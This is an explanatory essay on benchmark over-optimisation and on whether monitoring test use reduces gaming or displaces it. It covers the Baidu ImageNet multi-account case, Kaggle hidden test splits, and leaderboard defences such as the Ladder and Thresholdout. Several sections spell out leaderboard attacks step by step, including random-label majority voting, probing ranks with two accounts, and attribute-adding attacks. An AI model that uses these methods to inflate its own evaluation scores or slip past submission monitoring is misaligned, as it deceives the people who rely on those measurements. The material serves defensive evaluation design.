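# Does monitoring the use of AI evaluations reduce gaming or move it elsewhere?

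## How tests get over-optimised and how their use is controlled

An AI evaluation, also called a test or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run evaluations to measure what a system can do and what it will do. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that chief executives also tell shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that such scores appear in press releases and regulatory filings too.

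A developer can gain from a higher score even when the system is no better. Over-optimisation means raising a score by fitting the test, so that the score rises more than the ability or behaviour it stands for. Gaming is any action by a developer that raises a reported score without a matching real improvement, whether or not the developer intends it or breaks a rule. In response, organisers of evaluations have adopted use controls, which are rules on how developers may use a test. Organisers log who takes the test, limit how often anyone may take it, or restrict access to the questions. These controls may reduce gaming, but they may also move it to places nobody monitors. An organiser who checks only the test's own records will have trouble telling which has happened.

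### Training, validation and test data

A machine-learning system learns by adjusting itself to examples, so it can do well on those examples without having learned anything general. Developers therefore divide their data. They fit the system to the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions of it (for instance, to decide how long to train), and keep the test data for a final measurement. A held-out test consists of items that the developers never had, and a score on it shows how well the system handles new cases.

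Suppose a system would answer 70 percent of all questions of a given kind correctly. Its score on 1,000 of them, drawn at random, will be close to 70 percent, with a standard deviation of about 1.45 percentage points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000). By Hoeffding's inequality, whatever the system's true accuracy, the chance that its score on n questions exceeds that accuracy by more than τ is at most exp(−2τ²n). For 1,000 questions and an excess of five points, this bound is 0.7 percent. As Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, the guarantee holds only if the system is independent of the test data.

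Testing many systems on the same questions does little harm if developers fix all the systems beforehand. With 200 systems and 1,000 questions, the chance that even one score exceeds a system's true accuracy by more than seven percentage points is at most about 1 percent. The problem is adaptive reuse, in which developers look at one score before deciding what to submit next. Each score reveals a little about the particular questions in the test, and that information shapes the next version.

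Dwork and colleagues measured how far this can go on data that contain nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label that was effectively a coin flip, so no method could truly beat 50 percent. A simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the label in the training data and checked each one against the held-out data. The analyst kept an attribute only if the correlation had the same sign in both sets and was large enough, then built a simple classifier by adding up the attributes that remained. With 500 attributes selected, the classifier scored above 63 percent on the held-out data. Each check revealed little more than a yes or a no, but a few hundred of them together inflated the measured accuracy by about 13 points.

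Inflating the score on a small test takes far fewer answers. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) works through an attack on a small reused test in which six answers of "better" or "worse" guarantee an expected inflation of about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In simulation, the attack inflated the score by 14 points.

Ordinary developers seem to overfit to test sets much less than these constructions allow. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. According to Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute, statistics prescribed keeping test data locked away, but researchers put the test sets on the internet. Rankings still held up surprisingly well, with popular models placing in largely the same order on one image benchmark as on others. Their scores did not carry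 over, even between similar datasets. This is why Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning," a phrase quoted in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

That record comes mostly from systems trained on a dataset whose contents were known. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on much of the internet, so the training data can accidentally include test items or reworded versions of them, a problem called contamination. Talwar (2026) argues in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that curating that much text may be infeasible, and adds that a secret test can also leak through a break-in or repeated measurement.

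### The channels

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The pressure on AI evaluations inflates scores in several ways. One is the adaptive reuse just described, in which a developer submits repeatedly and uses the leaderboard's feedback to climb it. Another is choosing the best result from many trials, which requires no reaction to feedback. Simple arithmetic gives the size of this effect.

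Suppose a developer builds N equally good versions of a system and tests each once, so that their scores differ only by independent, bell-shaped noise with standard deviation s. On average, the highest score will exceed the true score by about 1.5s for N = 10, 2.0s for N = 27 and 2.75s for N = 200. On the 1,000-question test above, where s is 1.45 points, that is 2.2, 2.9 and 4.0 points. The same applies when developers test versions privately before publishing a single score, as on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes.

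Versions of one system tend to get the same questions wrong, so their errors are not independent, and a developer can select only on the noise that differs between them. If the noise has a correlation of 0.75 across versions, the expected excess is half what it would be with independent noise. Versions also differ in real quality, so the best score partly reflects a better system. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much selecting on the test still adds in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 random training settings and compared the version with the best validation score to the version with the best test score. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, choosing on the test added between 0.08 and 0.18 points, and in nearly half the runs both rules picked the same version. On a paraphrase-detection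 task, choosing on the test added 1.0 to 1.6 points.

On the three benchmarks that Fregonara and colleagues report most fully, the gain from selecting settings on the test was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 model-benchmark pairs, and model rankings barely changed. Both results depend on the set-up. The search chose settings without learning from earlier scores, and the study considered only one search at a time, whereas a popular test is used in thousands. Rankings held because every model was treated the same way, so a developer who selects on the test while rivals do not will still gain an advantage.

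A closely related practice is selective reporting, which means running several tests, versions or settings and publishing only the favourable results. Statisticians call this p-hacking or data dredging. The arithmetic is the same whether the N things are versions of a model, benchmarks, prompts or rules about how many attempts count. Readers cannot work out N from the published table.

Look-alike training uses tasks built to resemble those in a hidden test, so it requires neither access to the test's items nor luck. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) mentions a common suspicion that developers choose training examples closely resembling those in SWE-bench, a test of software repair, with effects similar to memorisation. The practice is hard to judge because working on similar tasks can also teach real skills. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) raises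 the concern that one model may rank above another because of more exposure to the type of task rather than greater ability. One proposed correction is to give every model the same practice before the test.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes training on look-alike tasks from contamination by the traces each leaves. A model trained on look-alikes scores well on the familiar benchmark but lower when the tasks are altered. On 89 coding tasks with changed requirements or changed starting code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0. Some of that drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. A contaminated model, when asked a single question, may go on to reproduce other test items and their answers word for word, even though they weren't in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, did this for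 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. Marking every reproduced item wrong lowered its average score over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items without having seen them.

The last channel is privileged access. Some developers see the items, the scoring code or extra results that their competitors do not, because they paid for the test, helped to build it or ran it in-house.

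### Three ways to control use

Logging means keeping a record of who ran an evaluation, when, on which system and with what result. It doesn't prevent repeated attempts, but it does reveal N, the number of attempts. A reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can allow for an excess of up to about two standard deviations. However, the log covers only runs on the organiser's own server, so it misses any that a developer with a copy of the questions makes elsewhere. It also counts a developer with two accounts as two developers.

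Rate limits cap the number of runs per account or per week. Under best-of-N selection, they reduce inflation by much less than they reduce attempts, because inflation grows slowly with N. Cutting 200 trials to 10 removes 95 percent of the attempts but only about 44 percent of the expected inflation. Caps work better against adaptive reuse. In the attack from *Gaming Without an Attacker*, inflation grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the same cut would remove about 78 percent.

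Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, called attempts to limit what data scientists do in practice "ill-fated". The alternative he developed with Dwork and others lets developers work as they like but limits the information they get from the held-out data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a system's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training score, which the developer already knows. If they disagree, it returns the held-out score with some random noise and counts that answer towards a fixed limit, after which it stops answering. The number of safe uses then grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out items. In the coin-flip experiment, this kept the simulated analyst from overfitting the held-out data. Thresholdout still limits use, but it counts only the queries that reveal information about the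 held-out data.

Restricted access keeps the test items, and sometimes the scoring code, away from developers. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) provides direct evidence that this can help when the items are a sample from a larger range of cases. In the study, three automated systems searched for better computer programs, with or without access to the evaluator's source code, which included the fixed test cases. On a family of signal-processing tasks, seeing the code raised the score on the original test by 0.093 on average. On new kinds of signal and noise, the advantage shrank to 0.009, and two of the three systems did slightly worse than they had without the code. These figures are rough because each configuration was run only three times. On a packing puzzle, where the test case is the entire task, seeing the code changed the score by less than 1 percent.

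Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from checking it. Esposito and Zhang propose publishing the procedures while protecting the items. In their model, an item's ability to distinguish between systems shrinks in proportion to its exposure, which includes both leaks of its content and optimisation against the test's format. Secrecy about the items does not prevent such optimisation, because a developer who knows the format can write similar questions without seeing the real ones. Testing a company's model over the internet also requires sending the questions to the company, and Talwar notes that earlier work lists training on such traffic as one route to contamination.

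| Channel | Logging | Rate limit | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated submission | Counts runs per account | Caps runs per account | Prevents unlimited runs on a private copy |
| Best of many trials | Counts trials on the organiser's server only | Caps trials on the organiser's server only | Forces trials onto that server |
| Choice of benchmark or setting | Exposes unreported runs, if the organiser publishes the log | Little effect | Little effect |
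| Look-alike training | No trace | No effect | Blocks the real items, leaves look-alikes |
| Privileged access | Records it, if the log covers insiders | Works if the cap binds insiders | Creates it, since somebody must hold the items |

### Why gaming might move

Displacement is a fall in gaming through a watched channel that a rise through an unwatched one partly or wholly offsets. Economists have a standard account of why it happens. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who pays an agent to do several tasks, some of them easier to measure than others. Their leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Basic skills show up in the scores and curiosity does not, so if the two compete for the teacher's effort, a stronger reward for the first draws effort away from the second. (A footnote records a cruder response.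 In 1989 a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught passing pupils the answers to a statewide test.)

In their formula, how much effort moves between two tasks depends on a ratio. The numerator is the amount by which an extra unit of work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, which is the cost of doing one more unit of it. The denominator is the amount by which an extra unit of work on that other task raises its own marginal cost. The tasks are substitutes when the ratio is positive.

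The same logic applies with a penalty in place of a reward and with two kinds of gaming in place of two kinds of teaching. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer puts effort e1 into a channel that the organiser watches and e2 into one that nobody watches. Each unit of effort brings a benefit of 1, in either channel. The cost is

(e1² + e2²)/2 + g·e1·e2 + m·e1

where m is the penalty that monitoring adds to each unit of watched effort. The number g says how far the channels compete for the same engineers, computers and time. The developer expands each channel until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives two conditions:

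e1 + g·e2 + m = 1

e2 + g·e1 = 1

Solving them gives e1 = (1 − g − m)/(1 − g²) and e2 = 1 − g·e1. With g = 0.5:

| Penalty m | Watched effort e1 | Unwatched effort e2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.25 halves gaming in the watched channel, a fall of 0.33. Gaming in the unwatched channel rises by 0.17, so half of the reduction has moved there. The second condition does not contain m, and under it e2 rises by g units for every unit that e1 falls. The displaced share therefore equals g whatever the size of the penalty, until watched effort reaches zero and raising the penalty further has no effect.

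When g = 0, the channels are independent, and the control reduces gaming without displacing any of it. As g approaches 1, nearly all of the gaming that the control prevents moves to the unwatched channel. g can also be negative. A developer who uses leaderboard scores to steer look-alike training needs the first channel to run the second, so a cap on submissions would reduce both. The displaced share also depends on the unwatched channel's marginal cost. If that cost rises twice as steeply, the share is g/2. This is the ratio from Holmstrom and Milgrom, with g as its numerator.

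Their analysis also suggests an alternative to more monitoring. When one task can't be measured, the employer may do best to weaken the reward for the task that can, even to the point of paying a fixed wage. In the illustration, cutting the benefit of gaming by a quarter in both channels, with no monitoring, lowers effort in each to 0.5 and total effort to 1.00, compared with 1.17 under the penalty of the same size. Test organisers seldom control how much a score is worth to a company, though, so this option is mostly open to those who act on the scores.

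Among other simplifications, the model treats gaming as deliberate. A careless crawl of the web can also contaminate training data with test questions by accident, and a penalty that nobody notices will not prevent that. We cannot know in advance whether g is closer to 0 or to 1 for a real pair of channels, so it has to be estimated from evidence.

### Evidence that could tell reduction from displacement

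Low recorded activity in a monitored channel could mean that gaming has fallen or that it has moved elsewhere. To tell which, an organiser needs to know the activity in that channel, the activity elsewhere (private trials, unreported benchmarks, training on look-alike tests), and the gap between reported scores and scores on a fresh independent test. When monitored activity falls, gaming has fallen if the gap also closes, and has moved if the gap stays the same while other activity grows.

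The gap matters most because it includes inflation from every channel, even unwatched ones where gaming is hard to observe. In the illustration, the log would show a 50 percent fall in gaming, but the gap would shrink by only 12.5 percent if effort in both channels inflates scores equally.

The gap is hard to measure. Talwar proves that an evaluator who sees only a model's answers on a possibly stale test can estimate its true accuracy only when a small number of cases make up most of the real use. This may be true of a transit agency's chatbot that is asked "How much is a monthly pass?" all day. For most purposes, the evaluator needs new test cases from the same source, and these always differ slightly from the old ones. When researchers rebuilt the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with new pictures, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet. Fregonara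 and colleagues report that a shift in the data, rather than gaming, largely explains the drops. A change in the gap after a control is introduced is therefore better evidence about gaming than a single gap, especially when it can be compared with the change for developers or tests without the control.

An experiment can replace some of this guesswork. *LeakScale* (2026) varies which test material a model sees and measures how its score changes. Finding a test item in the training data shows that the model was exposed to it, but only a comparison like this shows how much the exposure changed the score. *LeakScale* recommends that benchmark builders keep private variants of their items for these comparisons and repeat the measurement whenever the model or the test changes.

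Without such variants, researchers compare benchmarks with one another instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models looked more capable on benchmarks for which a leading company had publicly reported a result than on those for which none had. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for the reported benchmarks or reporting strategically. This is evidence against large-scale gaming, but the test is coarse. A single report by one company was enough to put a benchmark in the first group, and any real effect on a few heavily targeted benchmarks would be diluted by the rest.

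## ImageNet, 2015: a submission limit and thirty accounts

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge is a competition in identifying what photographs show. In its classification task, entrants sorted images into 1,000 categories. They had 1.2 million labelled images for training and 50,000 for validation, while the organisers withheld the labels of 100,000 test images. A system gave five labels per image and made an error if none was right. Teams uploaded their answers to a test server to learn their error rate. ImageNet (2015) quoted the limit from the server's page: "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week."

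On 11 May 2015 the Chinese search company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58 percent. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) presented this as the best result to date, ahead of Google's 4.82 percent and Microsoft's 4.94 percent. All three were below the 5.1 percent usually given for humans.

### What the organisers found

On 19 May the organisers announced that one unnamed group had got round the limit by creating several accounts. On 2 June they identified the group as Baidu (ImageNet, 2015), whose team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. More than 40 of those submissions came in the five days from 15 to 19 March.

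The server had recorded all this activity, but the organisers noticed the irregularities only on 14 May, three days after Baidu reported its result. In their first announcement, they wrote that the matter "was recently brought to our attention", so a tip may have prompted them to look. They then used the log to count the submissions, date them and plot them against everyone else's. On 22 May they told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's, and asked Baidu not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months.

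Ren Wu, who led the five-member team, apologised for what he called a mistake. VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* reports that Baidu then held an inquiry, which found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. The company dismissed Wu. He denied cheating in an email quoted in AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015). He read "you" in the rule as one person, so five authors could make about 260 submissions over the project, and he said the team had made about 200. He admitted that the team had twice made more than 10 in a week.

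The organisers' dates span almost 24 weeks, which is enough to check his argument.

| Reading of the limit | Allowed per week | Allowed in 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Two per team | 2 | 48 |
| Two per person, five people | 10 | 240 |
| Two per account, 30 accounts | 60 | 1,440 |

Wu's reading of the limit would allow the total number of submissions, but not the burst in March. Five people could have made at most 20 submissions in those five days, even if the days fell in two different weeks. The reading also doesn't explain why five people needed 30 accounts.

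A fuller explanation appears in a memo to Baidu staff (Baidu, 2015), signed by its head of research, Andrew Ng, and reposted on a web forum. According to the memo, some junior engineers had heard rumours that other organisations held multiple accounts and took this as permission. They built computer systems and did not specialise in vision, so they did not see why overfitting mattered. The memo also concedes "some ambiguity" in how the rules applied. dswalter, in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, reads the organisers' plots as showing that Baidu submitted more often than all other teams combined, which suggests that the rumours were largely untrue of this server and that most entrants kept roughly to the limit.

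The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence thought Wu's account plausible. In *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015), he distinguished between checking test results four times more often than the rules allow to learn about a model and doing so to game the competition. He suggested that the organisers analyse their full record of submissions to see which had happened. The motive matters more for how much to blame Wu than for how far to trust the 4.58 percent, because extra checks can inflate a score either way.

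### Picking the best of near-identical entries

The organisers named two harms. First, a team could submit many slightly different versions and keep the one that happened to do best on the test, gaining "a small but potentially significant advantage". The size of this advantage can be calculated.

At an error rate of 5 percent on 100,000 images, the standard error is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 100,000, or about 0.07 percentage points. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues resampled the test images and found a 99.9 percent interval of 6.40 to 6.92 percent for the 2014 winner's error rate of 6.66 percent. The formula gives almost exactly the same interval.

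If all 200 entries were equally good and their errors were independent, the best-of-N arithmetic implies that the luckiest would beat its true error rate by about 0.19 points on average. The best of the 48 entries that the rule allowed would have gained about 0.15. The other 152 would have added about 0.04 points, roughly 15 percent of Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google. Even the full 0.19 is smaller than that lead, although the best of 200 such entries would gain 0.24 or more by luck about one time in 20.

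These figures are too high, because versions of one system share many of their errors. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models and found that a typical pair was right or wrong together on 85 percent of images. Independent mistakes would have given 62 percent. (They counted only each model's first answer, a stricter measure than the one Baidu reported.)

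That level of agreement implies a correlation of about 0.6, which cuts the gain to about 63 percent of what it would be with no correlation. The 66 models included quite different designs, so variants of a single system should agree more. The gains below are in percentage points, and the correlation of 0.9 is a guess for near-identical variants.

| Entries | Independent | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
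|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (allowed) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 200 (made) | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The entries were not equally good either. Baidu's earlier published result was 5.98 percent, the figure that He and colleagues at Microsoft set out to beat in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). An entry near 6 percent had no chance of reaching 4.58 by luck, so only the later entries could have produced the best score. According to dswalter, the plots show scattered scores at first and then three tight clusters, the last ending with the winning submission. dswalter interprets the clusters as deliberate tuning on the test set. They do look like it, though he had no access to records of what the team changed between entries.

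This kind of selection therefore explains little of Baidu's 1.40-point improvement since the earlier result, and probably less than half of its lead over Google. It could still have decided a closer race. Google had led Microsoft by only 0.12 points, about what a team would gain from submitting 200 moderately correlated entries. Submitting 48 would gain nearly as much, so a team that obeyed the rule could have had most of the same advantage.

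### Steering research by test results

The second harm was that a team could use test scores to decide which methods to develop further, when it should have used the training and validation data. The number of submissions matters much more for this harm, which is called adaptive reuse.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes an attack that raises a leaderboard score without any knowledge of the subject. The attacker repeatedly submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. If a submission scores above 50 percent, the attacker keeps its answers, and otherwise reverses them all, so that each set of answers ends up slightly better than chance. Taking the majority answer to each question across all the sets then gives a score much better than chance. On 1,000 questions, about 1,000 submissions raised the score from 50 to 80 percent.

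The gain from steering depends on the ratio of submissions to questions. With 100,000 questions, 48 submissions would add about 0.7 points and 200 would add about 1.4. Going from 48 to 200 doubles this gain but raises the gain from picking the best entry by only about a quarter. If steering was the main danger, Baidu's extra submissions were more serious than the first calculation suggests.

Nobody accused Baidu of anything like this attack, and a team trying out ideas in good faith exploits the test far less efficiently. Mania and colleagues argue that similarity between models also limits this kind of overfitting, and later re-tests of ImageNet models on new images found little or no sign of it. Some of Baidu's progress also appeared on the validation images, where the team's models for low- and high-resolution pictures had error rates of 7.96 and 7.42 percent, and averaging the two models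 reduced the error rate to 6.97 percent. This evidence is imperfect because the team could tune on the validation images as much as it liked, but these results did not depend on the extra submissions to the test server.

The organisers wrote only that the results "may not be directly comparable" with other teams'. To stay neutral, they declined to help any team interpret or review its results. Testing Baidu's system on fresh images would have shown how much its 4.58 percent error rate overstated its accuracy. Without that test, the case is firm evidence that use of the test set moved to other accounts, but much weaker evidence that the score was wrong.

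### Accounts, people and teams

The limit applied to each account, but the company benefited from a better score on any of them. Opening a second account takes almost no effort and works almost as well as making more submissions on the first, so the cap gave a determined team little reason to submit less. Instead, it led the team to spread its submissions over 30 accounts. The organisers could still find them in the log afterwards because they all went through the same server.

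Extra accounts can also defeat more careful designs. Zheng considers a leaderboard that shows exact ranks and no scores. An attacker with two accounts submits a guess from one, changes a single answer and submits the result from the other. Whichever account ranks higher has the right answer to that question. The attacker repeats this for each question until the score is perfect.

The Ladder, a leaderboard proposed by Blum and Hardt, is meant to resist such probing. It shows only an account's best score so far, and updates it only when a new score beats it by a set margin. Zheng proves that the Ladder's error is at most of the order of the cube root of M log k / n, where M is the number of accounts a participant holds, k the number of submissions and n the number of test items. Increasing submissions from 48 to 200 raises this bound by about 10 percent, while increasing accounts from one to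 30 triples it. A participant who opens a new account for every submission learns as much from the Ladder as from an ordinary leaderboard.

ImageNet's organisers had teams register for the next challenge. The rules allowed each team up to five entries, one per algorithm, and did not count a change of parameters as a new algorithm (ImageNet, 2015). This prevents teams from submitting a batch of near-identical entries, provided the organisers can tell when two algorithms are really the same.

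Other challenges continued to count submissions per person, as Wu had, which gave larger teams more attempts. In *Max submission times for test phase*, zhentingwang (2022) asked the organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge whether its limit of five submissions applied to each team or each member. An organiser replied that it applied to each member because the platform worked that way, and conceded that this slightly favoured large teams. Less than two hours later, he changed the limit to five per team. The platform could not enforce this, so the organisers would delete all but each team's first five submissions.

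A medical-imaging challenge in 2023 allowed each participant three submissions. Only each member's first successful submission could count towards the result, and the team received the best of these. In a thread started by ruizhihou (2023), *all of the submissions from the same team are taken as the final result?*, another entrant worked out that a team of five could get 13 attempts. Four members would use all their attempts in turn, each improving on the last one's model, and the fifth would then submit the final version. By the same reasoning, one person with six accounts would have 16 attempts. The organisers promised to consider the point for future challenges but kept the rule for this one because some participants had already submitted under it.

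People can get around a per-team submission limit by competing separately and joining forces late. In AIcrowd's *Is teams allowed?*, an entrant recalls that this used to happen in early Kaggle competitions, and an organiser admits that private exchanges between participants are very difficult to detect. For open mergers, the rules in AIcrowd's *EPFL Machine Learning Project 1* forbid people to merge if their combined past submissions exceed what one team could have made by that date.

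People who secretly run several accounts remain a problem. In May 2026 the competition platform Zindi (2026) removed users from a leaderboard after complaints about multiple accounts. One participant objected that it had caught only the secondary accounts used for probing, and that whoever ran them still had a main account. Another proposed comparing submissions. This participant's own models used quite different methods, yet their predictions had a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, so a similarity above 0.99 between two accounts would be suspicious. This check would make better use of a log than counting submissions per account, but a cheat could evade it by altering the predictions a little more.

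Organisers can also remove the benefit of extra attempts. A ChaLearn contest on recognising cultural events, held in the same year as the Baidu incident, limited submissions per person. Entrants asked about this in the thread *Submission Limits* (vmalpani, 2015), and an organiser explained that nobody would see a score in the final phase and only a team's last submission would count. A larger team could submit more often, but it couldn't learn from the results or pick the best one.

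## Kaggle competitions: limited submissions and a hidden final test

Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions. It limits how often a team may submit, shows scores on only part of the test while a competition is running, and awards prizes based on the rest. These competitions provide the strongest evidence that controls on use can work, because every entry gets one score on the part its team could tune to and another on the hidden part. Apart from chance, the difference between the two scores is due to over-optimisation.

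### A public score and a private one

Organisers publish the training data with answers and the test items without them. Kaggle shuffles the test items and divides them into a public part and a private part, without telling entrants which items are in which. A team uploads its predictions for all of them, and the public leaderboard shows its score on the public part. Kaggle also scores the private part but reveals those scores only after the deadline, and they alone determine the winner. One contest, Photo Quality Prediction, had 3,600 public items and 8,400 private ones, and 200 teams made 1,830 submissions (Blum and Hardt, 2015, *The Ladder*).

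Kaggle usually limits how many submissions a team can make per day. CAUSEweb (2011) describes a classroom contest on Kaggle in which teams could submit once a day for about a month, and the top three averaged more than one submission every other day. Kaggle also rounds the scores it shows, typically to five decimal places.

### The random-label attack

Blum and Hardt's attack on the public leaderboard is a simpler form of Zheng's. If the public part of the test has n yes-or-no questions, the attacker makes k submissions of coin-flip answers and discards those that score below 50 percent instead of reversing them. The attacker then submits the most common answer to each question among the remaining submissions.

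A random submission misses 50 percent by a small amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Those in the better half beat 50 percent by about 0.4/√n on average, so each kept submission is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any public question. A majority vote strengthens this tendency, because the number of surplus correct votes grows in proportion to the number of voters while the random scatter grows only with its square root. Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). With the normal approximation, it comes to about 0.225 × √(k/n) as long as k is well below n. (Zheng's version gains about 40 percent more.)

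The table gives the false gain in percentage points.

| Submissions | 1,000 public items | 4,000 public items | 16,000 public items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 800 | 19.3 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

An organiser who wants to halve the false gain can therefore cut the number of submissions to a quarter or use four times as many test items. Rounding the scores hardly helps, because the attack works with scores accurate only to about 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. Five decimal places are precise enough for any test with fewer than 10 billion items.

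The attack fails completely on the private part of the test. Blum and Hardt simulated it with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which were used for the public score. The public score climbed, but the final submission did no better than guessing on the other 8,000 items, because none of the public scores had depended on them.

Something similar happened in a contest to detect the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, which drew close to 2,000 participants. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), Lubos Motl's team said it "played" the public leaderboard, adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score. The team finished first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. The chosen settings produced a sharp peak in its public score but not in its private score. When researchers resampled the test data, the winner's lead held, but second and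 third place could have been reversed.

### Leaderboards that reveal less

The hidden final test protects the prizes, but the public leaderboard remains inaccurate while the contest runs. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm to fix this. It scores submissions by their error, so lower is better, and needs a step size η chosen in advance.

1. Before a team's first submission, set its best error to infinity.
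2. When a submission arrives, compute its error on the public items.
3. If the error is lower than the team's best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, show it, and record it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

A coin-flip submission that does slightly better than average usually leaves the displayed score unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell which submissions to keep. Each improvement in the displayed score also makes the next one harder, so the score improves only about log k times in k coin-flip submissions. This limits how much the attacker can learn.

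Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable η, the displayed score is within a constant times (log k / n)^(1/3) of the true error of the team's best submission. Increasing k from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the error of an ordinary leaderboard under attack by 10, but multiplies this bound by only about 1.26. The bound is loose for small tests. With 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions, it is 0.12, or 12 percentage points, before multiplying by the constant. No method can guarantee better than a constant times √(log k / n), which is about 0.04 for the same test. In the simulated attack, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee, and its score stayed within the range expected from chance alone.

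The guarantee allows any number of submissions, but it assumes that the test items are independent draws from one source and that each team has one account. Zheng showed that using several accounts weakens it. Blum and Hardt offer a stricter variant with one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard, and every new submission must pass these in turn, whoever sends it. They also provide a version that sets its own margin by comparing the new submission item by item with the previous best and requiring an improvement of at least one standard error.

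When Blum and Hardt ran this last version on 1,785 real submissions from the Photo Quality contest, the leaderboard barely changed. Among the top 10 on the private leaderboard, only sixth and eighth place swapped. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The result is weaker evidence of the Ladder's benefits, because the contest had little overfitting to remove.

Thresholdout, the reusable holdout described earlier, answers a wider range of questions than the Ladder. The proof in Dwork and colleagues' *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) relies on differential privacy, which guarantees that replacing any one item in a dataset hardly changes the probability of any answer. For Thresholdout, the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε = 2B/(σn), n is the number of held-out items, σ sets the amount of noise, and B is the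 number of disagreements between training and held-out results that the algorithm may reveal. Answers that depend so little on any one item cannot reveal much about the particular sample, so an analyst cannot use them to fit that sample closely.

All these methods work less well when data are scarce, as they often are in medicine. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that defeated the Ladder on a simulated dataset of 120 cases, about a third of them public. Each case had 1,000 attributes, all unrelated to the outcome. The attacker submits 1,000 models, each using a single attribute, and notes the last one that improves the displayed score. That model's attribute happens to fit the public cases. The attacker keeps it, tries adding each of the other 999, and continues in the same way. After 10 rounds, the public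 error was about 0.4, on a scale where always guessing the average gives 1, but the expected error on the final data was still close to 1.

This attack takes 9,955 submissions, so an ordinary cap would stop it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also propose a variant called LadderBoot, which adds noise to the score. It scores each submission on perhaps 10 random samples of the public items, each drawn with repeats allowed, and displays the average. An attacker could average the noise away by submitting the same model many times, so the researchers still recommend a cap or a check for duplicates.

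They estimate that a challenge that now allows three submissions might safely allow 30 with the Ladder or 300 with LadderBoot. These estimates are rough, depend on the scoring rule and the models, and assume a far more aggressive attacker than most entrants are. They matter because a team with only three attempts can do little to exploit the leaderboard but also can't use the feedback to improve its model.

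### How much overfitting there was

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits most of its tests at random, so the public and private parts should be equally hard, and a higher public score suggests overfitting. They found little substantial overfitting, based on three comparisons that they made in most detail for the 34 contests scored by accuracy.

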